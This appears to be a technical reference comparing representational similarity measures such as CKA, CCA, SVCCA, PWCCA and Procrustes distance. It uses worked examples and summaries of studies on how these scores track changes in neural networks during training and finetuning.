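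1. Replace X with an orthonormal basis for its columns, Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and do the same for Y. This step, called whitening, gives every direction the same variance.
2. Compute the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and they equal the cosines of the principal angles in example space.
3. Average the correlations or their squares.

A CCA score can be the mean of the canonical correlations or the mean of their squares. Squaring lowers every correlation between 0 and 1, so the score is ambiguous unless the study specifies which mean it used. Klabunde and colleagues note that the mean of the squares is also called Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination.

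Stretching one direction of the four-input layer lowered CKA to 0.78. Whitening removes the stretch, so the canonical correlations between the original and stretched layers are both 1.

Whitening also amplifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and these may be mostly noise. Suppose 50 of a layer's 500 directions match another layer's perfectly, and the other 450 have correlations of 0.2. The mean correlation is then only 0.28, even if the 50 matching directions account for nearly all the variance.

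Unrelated layers can also score well. With n inputs, centered example space has n − 1 dimensions, and two random p-dimensional subspaces of it have an expected mean squared correlation of p/(n − 1). This is 0.5 for 500 neurons and 1,001 inputs, and once the neurons outnumber the inputs, CCA can't distinguish between representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that chance similarity also rises with width for other measures, including CKA.

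### SVCCA and its variance threshold

Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA to keep low-variance noise from affecting the score. They compute the SVD of each centered activation matrix and keep the top components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. They then apply CCA to the retained components and average the correlations, dividing by the number of components in the smaller set.

SVCCA's variance threshold can determine the result. Suppose the direction separating A from B in the four-input layer has 90% of the variance at one checkpoint and the direction separating C from D has 10%. At the next checkpoint, these percentages are swapped. With a 99% threshold, SVCCA keeps both directions at both checkpoints and gives a similarity of 1. With a 90% threshold, it keeps only the A–B direction at the first checkpoint and only the C–D direction at the second, so the similarity is 0. CKA,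 which has no threshold, gives 0.22.

Raghu and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron separately, so CCA between the activations before and after it would be exactly 1. SVCCA was slightly lower because the rescaling changed which top directions made up 99% of the variance.

Convolutional layers also require a choice of what counts as a row or column, because each filter produces a value at every position in the image. When comparing the same layer at two checkpoints, Raghu and colleagues treat each position in each image as a separate row, so a layer with c filters has c columns. When comparing different layers, they treat each filter at each position as a separate column, because positions in different layers don't correspond.

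The SVCCA paper argues that networks need only a few of their available directions. In an image network, 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. The paper also reports that layers settle in order, starting near the input, and so proposes Freeze Training, which stops updating the early layers partway through training. In tests on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, this saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

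### PWCCA and its weights

PWCCA keeps all the canonical correlations but weights each by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* because a plain average treats every direction as equally important, although networks can perform well using only a fraction of them. They tested it on synthetic representations with known numbers of shared and unshared dimensions. As the share of unshared dimensions grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated the common structure, while PWCCA stayed roughly stable and SVCCA fell between the two.

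Each canonical correlation ρᵢ comes with a pattern hᵢ over the inputs, namely the weighted sum of X's neurons that CCA found, scaled to length 1. The weight is the total size of the dot products between this pattern and the activations xⱼ of each neuron:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

Suppose a later checkpoint of the four-input layer keeps the A–B direction exactly, but its other direction has a correlation of 0.2 with the old C–D direction. The dot products add up to 8.49 for A–B and 2.83 for C–D, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. PWCCA is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.60.

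Squaring the dot products instead of taking their absolute values would make the weights equal the shares of variance, which are 0.9 and 0.1 here. Kornblith and colleagues show that also squaring the correlations makes the score equal the fraction of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. They also point out that PWCCA, unlike CCA, can change when the representation rotates.

The weights come from only one representation, so swapping X and Y can change the score. A study that compares each checkpoint with the final model should state which one supplied the weights.

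The original study used CCA to separate stable from unstable parts of a representation. After a network's performance levelled off, many of the canonical correlations with its final representation were still changing. Morcos and colleagues took the 100 directions that had changed least between an early checkpoint and the halfway point, and the 100 that had changed most. The stable directions stayed stable, while the others soon became uncorrelated with their earlier state. They interpret the unstable directions as noise the task doesn't need. Only the second half of training tests whether the division lasts, because the groups were picked for their similarity at the halfway point. They also report that recurrent language models, which process text one token at a time, converge from the bottom up, as image networks had.

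### Four sources of a subspace in neuron space

The top principal components of the activations are the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most. To compute them, one collects activations, centers them and keeps the first k right singular vectors from the SVD. *One Model to Translate Them All?* did this for translation models finetuned on different language pairs. The models used largely the same neurons, but their top principal components diverged substantially in the upper layers. As with CKA, the result depends on the input texts.

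A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech. Its weights span the subspace of directions that predict the label. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used probes because they wanted to compare tasks whose datasets contained different sentences, which SVCCA and PWCCA don't allow. However, a probe only shows that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it.

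Probes can find directions that principal components miss. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finetuned a language model on two datasets in sequence and trained a probe to tell from the activations which dataset a piece of information came from. The probe succeeded, but the activations for the two datasets overlapped completely along the first two principal components, and the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. Comparing only the top few components across checkpoints could therefore miss this change.

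The singular vectors of a weight matrix show which directions the layer amplifies most. If activations are written as columns, the right singular vectors are directions in the layer's input and the left ones are directions in its output. Jin and colleagues compared the weights before and after finetuning, while *LoRA* and *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* analysed the change in weights, ΔW. The full weights and ΔW can give very different angles, because a small update may barely change the main directions of W but still have strong directions of its own. Neither approach requires input data, so a large angle may involve directions that rarely appear in real activations.

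Directions chosen in advance show how a change relates to features that researchers have already identified. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a published dictionary of 16,384 directions for each layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features, had learned these directions from the original model. The paper trained another autoencoder on the changes that finetuning made to the activations, then compared its directions with the published ones, both one by one and through the principal angles between the top 256 directions of each dictionary. A fixed dictionary provides the same reference for every checkpoint, but a new feature may have no counterpart in it.

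### Choosing the dimension k

If k is too small, the subspace leaves out directions that matter. If k is too large, even unrelated subspaces overlap substantially because they have little room to differ. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a p-neuron layer have an expected overlap of k/p. For a 512-neuron layer, this is about 0.02 at k = 10 and 0.5 at k = 256.

When two subspaces both fill the whole space, every principal angle between them is 0°. Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors of each weight matrix. In a square matrix of full rank, the left singular vectors span the whole output space and the right ones span the whole input space, so the angles between the subspaces before and after finetuning are 0° however much the weights changed. In a full-rank rectangular matrix, only the singular vectors for the longer dimension can give larger angles.

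Comparing individual singular vectors in order of size avoids this, but two components that swap ranks then look like two 90° rotations. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) distinguishes such vector-level measures from subspace-level ones. In the four-input layer whose two directions exchanged their variances, the neuron-space angle is 90° at k = 1, and both angles are 0° at k = 2. Sampling noise alone may swap components with nearly equal variance, so the score is unstable when the cutoff falls between them.

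Instead of fixing k, researchers can fix the share of variance or of squared singular values to keep, as SVCCA does. Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CERSA*, keep 90–95% of the sum of squared singular values when choosing which weight directions to finetune. In a large image transformer, this often took between 10% and 50% of the dimensions, depending on the layer and type of matrix. A threshold adapts k to each layer, but k can then also change between checkpoints, and the score may change because one subspace has grown.

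A safer approach is to report the score over a range of k and compare it with controls. *LoRA* varied the dimensions of both subspaces and found an overlap above 0.5 between the top directions of the rank-8 and rank-64 adapters, but little overlap among the rest. An average over all eight directions would have hidden this pattern. The paper also compared adapters from two random seeds with a pair of random matrices, which shared no top directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which removes language-related directions from a model's activations, repeats its test at eight ranks from 1 to 100. Its controls include random directions and the top principal components, since removing any high-variance direction might affect the model, even if that direction is unrelated to language.

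## Why the two kinds of measure disagree

CKA and CCA both follow from the SVD of each centered layer, in which every direction has a pattern over the inputs, u, and a squared singular value, λ = σ². Every pattern is centered and has length 1, so the dot product ⟨uᵢˣ, uⱼʸ⟩ is the correlation between pattern i of layer X and pattern j of layer Y. Kornblith and colleagues write both scores as sums over the squares of these correlations:

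mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢˣ, uⱼʸ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢˣ λⱼʸ ⟨uᵢˣ, uⱼʸ⟩² / √(Σᵢ (λᵢˣ)² · Σⱼ (λⱼʸ)²)

Here p₁ is the number of directions in the smaller representation. CCA counts every pair of directions equally, whereas CKA weights each pair by the product of the two directions' variances.

### Replacement, reweighting and rotation

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be centered, uncorrelated patterns of length 1. Suppose a layer has four neurons, two of them silent, and starts as X = [3u₁, u₂, 0, 0], so the first neuron has nine times the variance of the second. The table shows three ways the layer might look at a later checkpoint.

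| Change | Later checkpoint Y | CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation | Neuron-space angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | [3u₁, u₃, 0, 0] | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0°, 0° |
| Reweighting | [u₁, 3u₂, 0, 0] | 0.22 | 1 | 0°, 0° |
| Rotation | [0, 0, 3u₁, u₂] | 1 | 1 | 90°, 90° |

In the replacement, the weaker neuron switches from its old pattern to an unrelated one. Only u₁ appears in both checkpoints, so the numerator of CKA is 9 × 9 = 81. The denominator is √(9² + 1²) × √(9² + 1²) = 82, so CKA is 81/82. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

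The reweighting is the earlier case in which two directions swap their variances of 9 and 1. CKA is then (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/(9² + 1²) = 18/82, or about 0.22, while both canonical correlations are 1. The rotation moves the same patterns to different neurons, which changes only the neuron-space angles.

CKA gives weak directions less weight than their share of the variance, because each term contains a product of two variances. The replaced direction held 10% of the variance, but replacing it lowered CKA by only 1.2%. The effect is stronger when the remaining variance is spread over many directions. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and 100 others hold 0.1% each, replacing all 100 with unrelated patterns leaves CKA at 0.9999, while the mean squared canonical correlation falls to 0.01.

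Finetuning could involve replacement, reweighting or rotation. A short run on a narrow task may replace the low-variance directions of a trained network while leaving the high-variance ones unchanged, or it may reweight the network by amplifying features it already had. Computing both CKA and CCA on the same activations helps distinguish these cases. High CKA with low CCA suggests replacement, and low CKA with high CCA suggests reweighting. If both are high, large neuron-space angles suggest rotation. Low CCA alone doesn't show that the network learned anything useful, since the replaced directions may already have been irrelevant. A linear probe restricted to the new directions could test whether they carry information about the finetuning task.

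Kornblith and colleagues also describe a check for each direction. Multiplying a pattern uᵢˣ by its own layer's Gram matrix, XXᵀ, scales it to length λᵢˣ without changing its direction. The check multiplies the same pattern by YYᵀ and records the new length and the cosine with the original pattern. For the reweighting, the cosines stay at 1 while the lengths change from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9. For the replacement, u₁ behaves as before and the length of u₂ falls to 0. When they applied the check to two image networks with different random initializations, they found agreement mainly along the largest directions, and along far fewer directions than the layers had neurons.

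Canonical ridge, a regularised version of CCA, interpolates between the two scores. It uses the CKA formula with each variance λ replaced by λ/(λ + κ), where the researcher chooses κ. For layers with the same number of directions, κ = 0 gives the mean squared canonical correlation, and the score approaches linear CKA as κ grows. The replacement example scores 0.76 at κ = 1. Kornblith and colleagues consider the method less useful for exploratory work because κ is one more setting that can determine the result.

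### The case for weighting by variance

One argument for CKA is a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. It applies to any score that stays the same when X is multiplied by an invertible matrix. If X and Y are both n × p matrices of rank n, they get the same score against any third representation Z.

The proof constructs a matrix that turns X into Y. Since the n rows of X are linearly independent, one can add p − n rows to make an invertible p × p matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A score that is unchanged by multiplication by any invertible matrix therefore can't distinguish X from Y, even if X comes from a trained network and Y holds random numbers. Centering removes one dimension from example space but doesn't solve the problem.

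A language model study with one row per text can hit this limit. With 1,000 texts and a layer of 4,096 neurons, CCA will normally give a perfect score to any pair of checkpoints. Using every token as a row adds inputs, and SVCCA's truncation reduces the number of directions. The theorem is a reason to collect enough data or truncate, but it doesn't show that a measure should weight directions by their variance when data are plentiful.

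Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotation but respond to unequal rescaling, because gradient descent does. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step to lower the loss. In linear regression, each step multiplies the remaining error along an input direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the direction's variance. With variances of 9 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, ten steps practically eliminate the error along the first direction but leave 35% of it along the second. Rescaling a direction therefore changes how fast a model learns from it, and can change the final solution if training stops early. Rotating the inputs changes neither.

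This argument concerns what a network will learn next from a representation. It doesn't show that a finished network's outputs depend on the scale of the representation's directions, because the next layer's weights can compensate for that scale. The argument is stronger for finetuning, where each checkpoint is also the starting point for further training.

Some direct evidence suggests that scale carries information. Separately trained networks develop similar large principal components. In the translation Transformers from the earlier layer-matching table, one step in each block only rescales individual neurons. That step raised linear CKA's layer-matching accuracy by 17 percentage points and left CCA's unchanged, since CCA can't detect rescaling. The learned scales must therefore have followed a pattern specific to each layer and consistent across the ten models.

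### What the layer-matching test measures

The best-known evidence for CKA is a test that matches layers between networks trained from different random initializations. The table compares ten image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten Transformers. It uses the Transformers' activations from directly after the attention or feed-forward step.

| Score | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
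| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1% | 90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6% | 95.3% |
| CCA, mean | 1.4% | 94.9% |

Kornblith and colleagues report that every index passed the test on Transformers. The lowest accuracy, 36.9% for linear regression in the residual stream, was well above the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 layers.

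The results for the image networks look more like a systematic error than weak discrimination. Mean CCA was right far less often than the 11.1% expected from random guessing among the networks' nine eligible layers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, suggest overfitting as a possible cause. CCA and linear regression both fit weights to the data, and the original test scored them on the same images used for fitting. With enough neurons, such fits can find strong correlations between layers that have little in common.

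The layer sizes are consistent with this explanation. The first layers of the image networks output 16,384 numbers per image, and the test used 50,000 images, so the widest layers had a large built-in advantage. CCA did well on the Transformers, whose layers were all equally wide and were tested on far more tokens than each layer had neurons. The two experiments also differed in architecture and task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overfitting, but it weakens the image result as evidence against CCA when inputs are plentiful.

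In a later comparison, which Avitan and Golan summarise, Han and colleagues did cross-validate the regression, fitting it on some inputs and scoring it on others. The task was to identify a network's architecture from its activations. When the true architecture was among the candidates, CKA always ranked it highest, while regression identified most but not all architectures. When the true architecture was missing, CKA separated convolutional networks from transformers poorly, and regression chose the wrong family somewhat less often. CKA's advantage at exact identification was much smaller than it had been with the image networks.

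Even a perfect result on this coarse test wouldn't show that a score can detect change within a run. A score does well on the test by ignoring the differences between two networks that learned the same task, but studying finetuning requires a score that responds to slight changes in one network. The test also uses only the ranking of the layers, so a score of 0.999 for the right layer and 0.998 for its neighbour counts as a success, as would 0.6 and 0.3. Neither result shows how much the score would change if finetuning replaced a tenth of the layer's variance.

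### When variance is a poor guide to importance

Weighting by variance makes sense if a network relies most on its highest-variance directions. The OLMo-2 result at the beginning of this reference is a counterexample, since removing the ten highest-variance directions barely changed the model's multiple-choice score. Experiments that delete low-variance components, covered with the evidence on behaviour, test whether those directions matter too. If the task depends on low-variance directions, CKA can stay close to 1 while the useful part of the representation changes.

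Large directions that carry nothing useful cause the opposite error. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when strong, irrelevant noise spreads over many dimensions of one of two otherwise identical representations, CKA falls to at most roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and P is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. A single strong direction can also lower CKA. If X = [u₁] and Y = [u₁, 3u₂], Y still contains everything in X, but CKA is 1/√82, or 0.11.

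Rescaling a layer's neurons can also lower CKA without changing what the network computes, provided the next layer undoes the rescaling. If the weaker neuron in X = [3u₁, u₂] grows tenfold, CKA between the old and new layer is 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows more generally that rescaling and duplicating neurons can produce a wide range of similarity scores between representations that predict each other perfectly. Its results use RSA, but the same changes alter the Gram matrices that CKA compares. The paper also constructs alternative measures that remove these arbitrary scales, for example by weighting equally each neuron the task requires.

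This supports Raghu and colleagues' original argument for CCA, that a change the next layer can undo isn't a change in what the network represents. It also means that a drop in CKA can't by itself establish that a network's function changed. It doesn't show that training produces large rescalings that the next layer undoes.

A measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation also ignores how directions are scaled, which can hide real differences between models even with a great deal of data. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models so that it predicted people's choices of the odd one out among three images. They then generated artificial choices from one fitted model at a time, refitted all 20 models and checked which one predicted new choices best. The model that had generated the data predicted the new choices best less than 80% of the time,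 even with millions of choices. They attribute the errors mainly to how the fitted transformations changed the models' geometry, along with the effective dimensionality of the transformed features. The artificial choices were as noisy as human ones, so noiseless activations might be easier to tell apart.

The disagreement might matter less for networks under tight constraints. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no spare neurons, and two adjacent layers match up to a linear map, the individual neurons in the first of those layers must also match, up to order and scale. They conclude that the choice of metric then matters little. Trained networks often don't meet these conditions. In the SVCCA experiments, a small fraction of a layer's directions was enough for nearly full accuracy, leaving many others that CKA and CCA can treat differently.

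*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which uses CKA and RSA, acknowledges that the field has no consensus on how to define representational similarity. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that common measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialisation learn similar representations. For a training study, it seems more useful to decide which changes should count than to look for a score that is right in general. Reweighting should count if the question is which features a layer emphasises, but not if the question is whether information entered or left the layer.

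### Dogs, cars and the choice of inputs

The large shared direction in the replacement example could be the difference between categories. In a set of photographs of dogs, cars and furniture, any good image classifier will place dogs near each other and far from cars. This gives the Gram matrices of different networks the same block structure, with high similarities inside each category. If that structure accounts for most of the variance, CKA will be high even when the networks arrange the dog images differently relative to one another.

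*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that this happens whenever the inputs span many categories, so that CKA measures "shared task competence more than shared representation". The paper grew out of two entries to a competition at the Re-Align Workshop. One part of the competition asked entrants to pick 1,000 images that would minimize the average CKA across about 141 vision models.

*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the winning Re-Align Workshop entry, splits the activations into X = M + W, where each row of M is the average for that image's category and W holds the deviations from that average. If all the images belong to one category, every row of M is the same, so centering removes M and CKA depends only on W. In the replacement example, this would be like deleting u₁ and comparing only u₂ with u₃, which lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0.

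The team therefore drew its images from 6,250 photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid. The models' average CKA was about 0.45 on the final selection, compared with 0.61 for the entry ranked 72nd. *Dogs aren't Cars* connects the remaining disagreement to known differences between architectures, such as whether a model relies more on texture or shape.

The low score came partly from the restriction to dogs and partly from the team's long search for the images that lowered CKA most on 25 of the models. A competing entry, Re-Align Workshop's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection*, searched for images that the models represented differently, without restricting the images to one category, and reached an average CKA of about 0.46. Neither entry compares random dog photographs with random mixed photographs, which would have shown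 how much the restriction lowers CKA without a search. The restriction also left some category differences in place, contrary to the claim in *Dogs aren't Cars*, because dog breeds are themselves classes that ImageNet classifiers learn to distinguish.

The evidence from Kornblith and colleagues is mixed. In the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, about ten directions were shared across random starts, the same as the number of classes. But their within-class check, mentioned earlier, hardly changed the scores. One possible explanation is that these networks had the same architecture, so they may also have represented the finer distinctions similarly, whereas the competition compared many architectures. Checkpoints from one finetuning run are more like these networks, though finetuning may be meant to change the finer distinctions.

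In the other half of the competition, teams had to find the 20 models with the highest average CKA. The winning team had expected vision transformers to form the tightest group. Its Re-Align Workshop paper, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, reports that a search chose small convolutional networks instead, with an average CKA of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the competition's baseline. *Dogs aren't Cars* interprets this as a sign that small networks lack room for anything beyond the category structure that every classifier needs. That fits the argument about categories, but the team selected these models for their high CKA and didn't vary capacity separately.

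Other measures raise similar concerns. *Back Into Plato's Cave* compares image and text models by whether they give each input the same nearest neighbours. Agreement falls substantially as the dataset grows from about a thousand samples to millions, and the remaining agreement reflects coarse meaning. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how the choice of inputs affects results for speech models. They used RSA to compare the models' arrangement of vowels with the vowels' acoustic arrangement in 15 languages. Trained models scored about 0.05 higher than simple spectral features. Comparing a different set of the same number of vowels changed that gap by 0.15 on average. Switching from RSA to CKA or to a rotation-based distance preserved the gap's sign and order of magnitude. All three measures ignore rotation but not unequal rescaling, so the experiment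 provides little evidence about how CKA compares with CCA.

A finetuning study could run the within-class check by topic. Suppose CKA stays at 0.99 on mixed texts but drops to 0.8 within medical questions. The model still separates medicine from law and cookery much as before, but its representations of medical questions have changed relative to one another.

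## Whether the scores follow what the network does

A similarity score can fall while a network works as well as before, or stay high while the network loses an ability. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Networks that encode their inputs in the same way can support the same predictions, but so can networks that encode them differently. A network can still lose an ability while its score stays high, because scores rarely reach exactly 1, and a CKA of 0.99 leaves room for large changes in low-variance directions.

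Testing for either error requires some measure of what the network does. Most studies use the network's outputs, its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, or the accuracy of a linear probe on one layer, which is the most indirect of the three.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Ding and colleagues tested five measures: linear CKA, the mean canonical correlation, the mean squared canonical correlation, PWCCA and orthogonal Procrustes distance. The last is a classical statistic that the papers introducing SVCCA and PWCCA don't mention. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and records the squared distance that remains:

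d(X, Y) = min ‖Y − XQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding and colleagues center each activation matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm, so the distance is between 0 and 2.

The table shows this distance for the earlier four-neuron layer, whose two active neurons had variances in the ratio 9 to 1. Every column gives dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

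| Change | 1 − CKA | 1 − mean squared canonical correlation | Half the Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the weaker pattern | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Swap of the two variances | 0.78 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rotation onto other neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replaced pattern held 10% of the variance, and replacing it raises the Procrustes distance by 10% of its range. The increase is the same when that 10% is spread over 100 directions, though replacing them barely changes CKA. In these examples, Procrustes distance weights each shared pattern by the product of its standard deviations in the two representations, instead of the product of its variances, so it gives weak directions more weight than CKA does but less than CCA does. Like CKA, it can't detect a pure rotation between checkpoints.

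### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues say a measure should respond to changes that affect a network's function (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They first tested both properties informally on BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. Such models behave similarly, so their corresponding layers should score as close together. PWCCA placed the two models' seventh layers further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better and could distinguish layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance performed between the two, separating layers only when they were four or five apart.

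To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and fitted a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the altered and intact layers exceeded the typical distance between networks trained from different random seeds. The probe on the intact last layer was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

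| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Deleting all but about 23 of the layer's 768 components therefore lowered CKA less than changing the random seed did. This test uses the least favourable order for CKA, because it deletes the directions with the least weight first. The difference between seeds is also a high threshold for a training study, since two checkpoints of one run are usually much more similar than two seeds. Against a smaller baseline, a researcher might notice the drop in CKA after far fewer deletions. Even so, the probe results show that CKA can give very little weight to directions that carry usable information.

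Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found a simpler case of high CKA without shared function. They compared three image networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one left untrained. CKA between the early layers of the normal network and those of the other two was relatively high. Yet their filters looked nothing alike, and probes confirmed that they were not equally useful. One possible reason is that early layers do little to change how the images relate to one another, whatever their filters compute, so much of the similarity comes from the images themselves.

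### Ranking models by how differently they behave

The informal tests assume that changing the seed doesn't matter and that deleting a component does. Ding and colleagues avoided that assumption by measuring function directly. They chose the representation with the highest accuracy in a collection as a reference, then recorded each other representation's distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy between the two. A good distance measure should rank the representations in the same order as their accuracy differences. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings for the language models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

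| What varied | Accuracy measured | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe, question–answer pairs | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Finetuning seed | HANS | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
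| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Number test | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance for its consistency. It came second in five rows and first in one. Its average was 0.58, slightly above 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

The HANS row is the closest to a finetuning study. It covers 100 copies of BERT that were finetuned from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the finetuning seed differed. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts based on shared words. The scores predicted some of the difference on HANS even though all the activations came from ordinary sentences.

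CKA's performance varied by layer. According to the supplement from Ding and colleagues, its correlation was 0.66 at layer 7, slightly the best of any measure, but 0.19 at layer 12, where Procrustes distance reached 0.47 and PWCCA 0.57. CKA was significantly worse than both in layers 8 to 12, while in earlier layers the differences were mostly within the margin of error. Finetuning on three labels may leave the last layers with a few large directions that separate the labels. If all 100 copies share those directions, CKA would stay high even if the copies differed in other ways. This weakness matters because researchers who study finetuning often look at the last layers first.

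The same results count against the informal specificity test. PWCCA failed that test because it was highly sensitive to random seeds, but here the seeds changed behaviour, and a measure sensitive to them did better. The plain mean canonical correlation, which Ding and colleagues report only in the supplement, did slightly better still, averaging 0.58 over the 12 layers.

No measure did well when both the pretraining and finetuning seeds varied. For 100 image networks tested on corrupted photographs, the correlations for CKA and Procrustes distance averaged about 0.06. Ding and colleagues published these cases as a challenge for later measures.

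### Moving some of the points

The opposite error occurs when CKA falls but the network loses nothing. Davari and colleagues prove how far it can fall when some of the inputs move together. Take a centered representation X and shift all but a share ρ of its points by a distance c in one direction of neuron space. Call the points left in place S. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

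ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

The first factor depends only on how many points stay. It is 1 if half of them do and 0.11 if 10% do.

The second factor is the squared distance from the centre to the mean of S, divided by the average squared distance from the centre to the individual points in S. It is small when the points in S surround the centre and large when they form a tight group away from it.

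PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It estimates how many directions the representation fills. Ten equal variances give 10, and variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or 1.22.

Suppose 10% of the points stay in place, the ratio of squared distances is 0.5, and the participation ratio is 10. The limit is then 0.111 × 0.5 × 3.16, or about 0.18.

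The formula follows from how CKA weights directions by variance. After a very large shift, nearly all the variance in the copy lies along the gap between the points that moved and those that didn't. CKA then depends on how much of the original variance is explained by which points moved. The product of the first two factors is this share, 5.6% in the example, and the participation ratio comes from CKA's denominator. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, the shift doesn't change the network's output.

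Moving a single outlier is a special case, because after centering it is equivalent to moving all the other points the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, ρ is 0.0001. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre and the participation ratio is 10, the limit is about 0.0003. CKA only approaches this limit for an extreme outlier. If the point moves at right angles to the rest of the data, it has to travel about 56 times the typical distance from the centre before CKA drops to 0.7.

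Davari and colleagues also tried the shift on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, set side by side with a flat boundary between them, and moved one cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. Under the theorem, the limit for this arrangement is about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, the setting that had been worst at matching layers.

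They repeated the experiment on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, using 10,000 images. They moved points in directions that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, so the same linear classifier got over 90% of the images right before and after the move. Moving a whole class soon brought CKA close to 0. Moving a single image could do the same, but the image had to move much further.

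Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear CKA, like RSA, can tend to zero even when two layers compute the same function and predict each other exactly through a linear map.

### Heatmaps made to order

In the experiments above, researchers altered the activations by hand. Davari and colleagues also showed that a network can learn to produce almost any pattern of CKA scores. They took a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while making the CKA heatmap of its layers match a target. They adjusted the balance between these two goals during training so that accuracy stayed close to the original.

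| Target for the heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity between the first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They then chose pictures as targets, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. The pictures were recognisable in the resulting heatmaps, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also removed the large bright squares typical of very wide networks. The heatmap of a network five times the standard width came to resemble that of a narrow one, and the network's accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 93.7% before.

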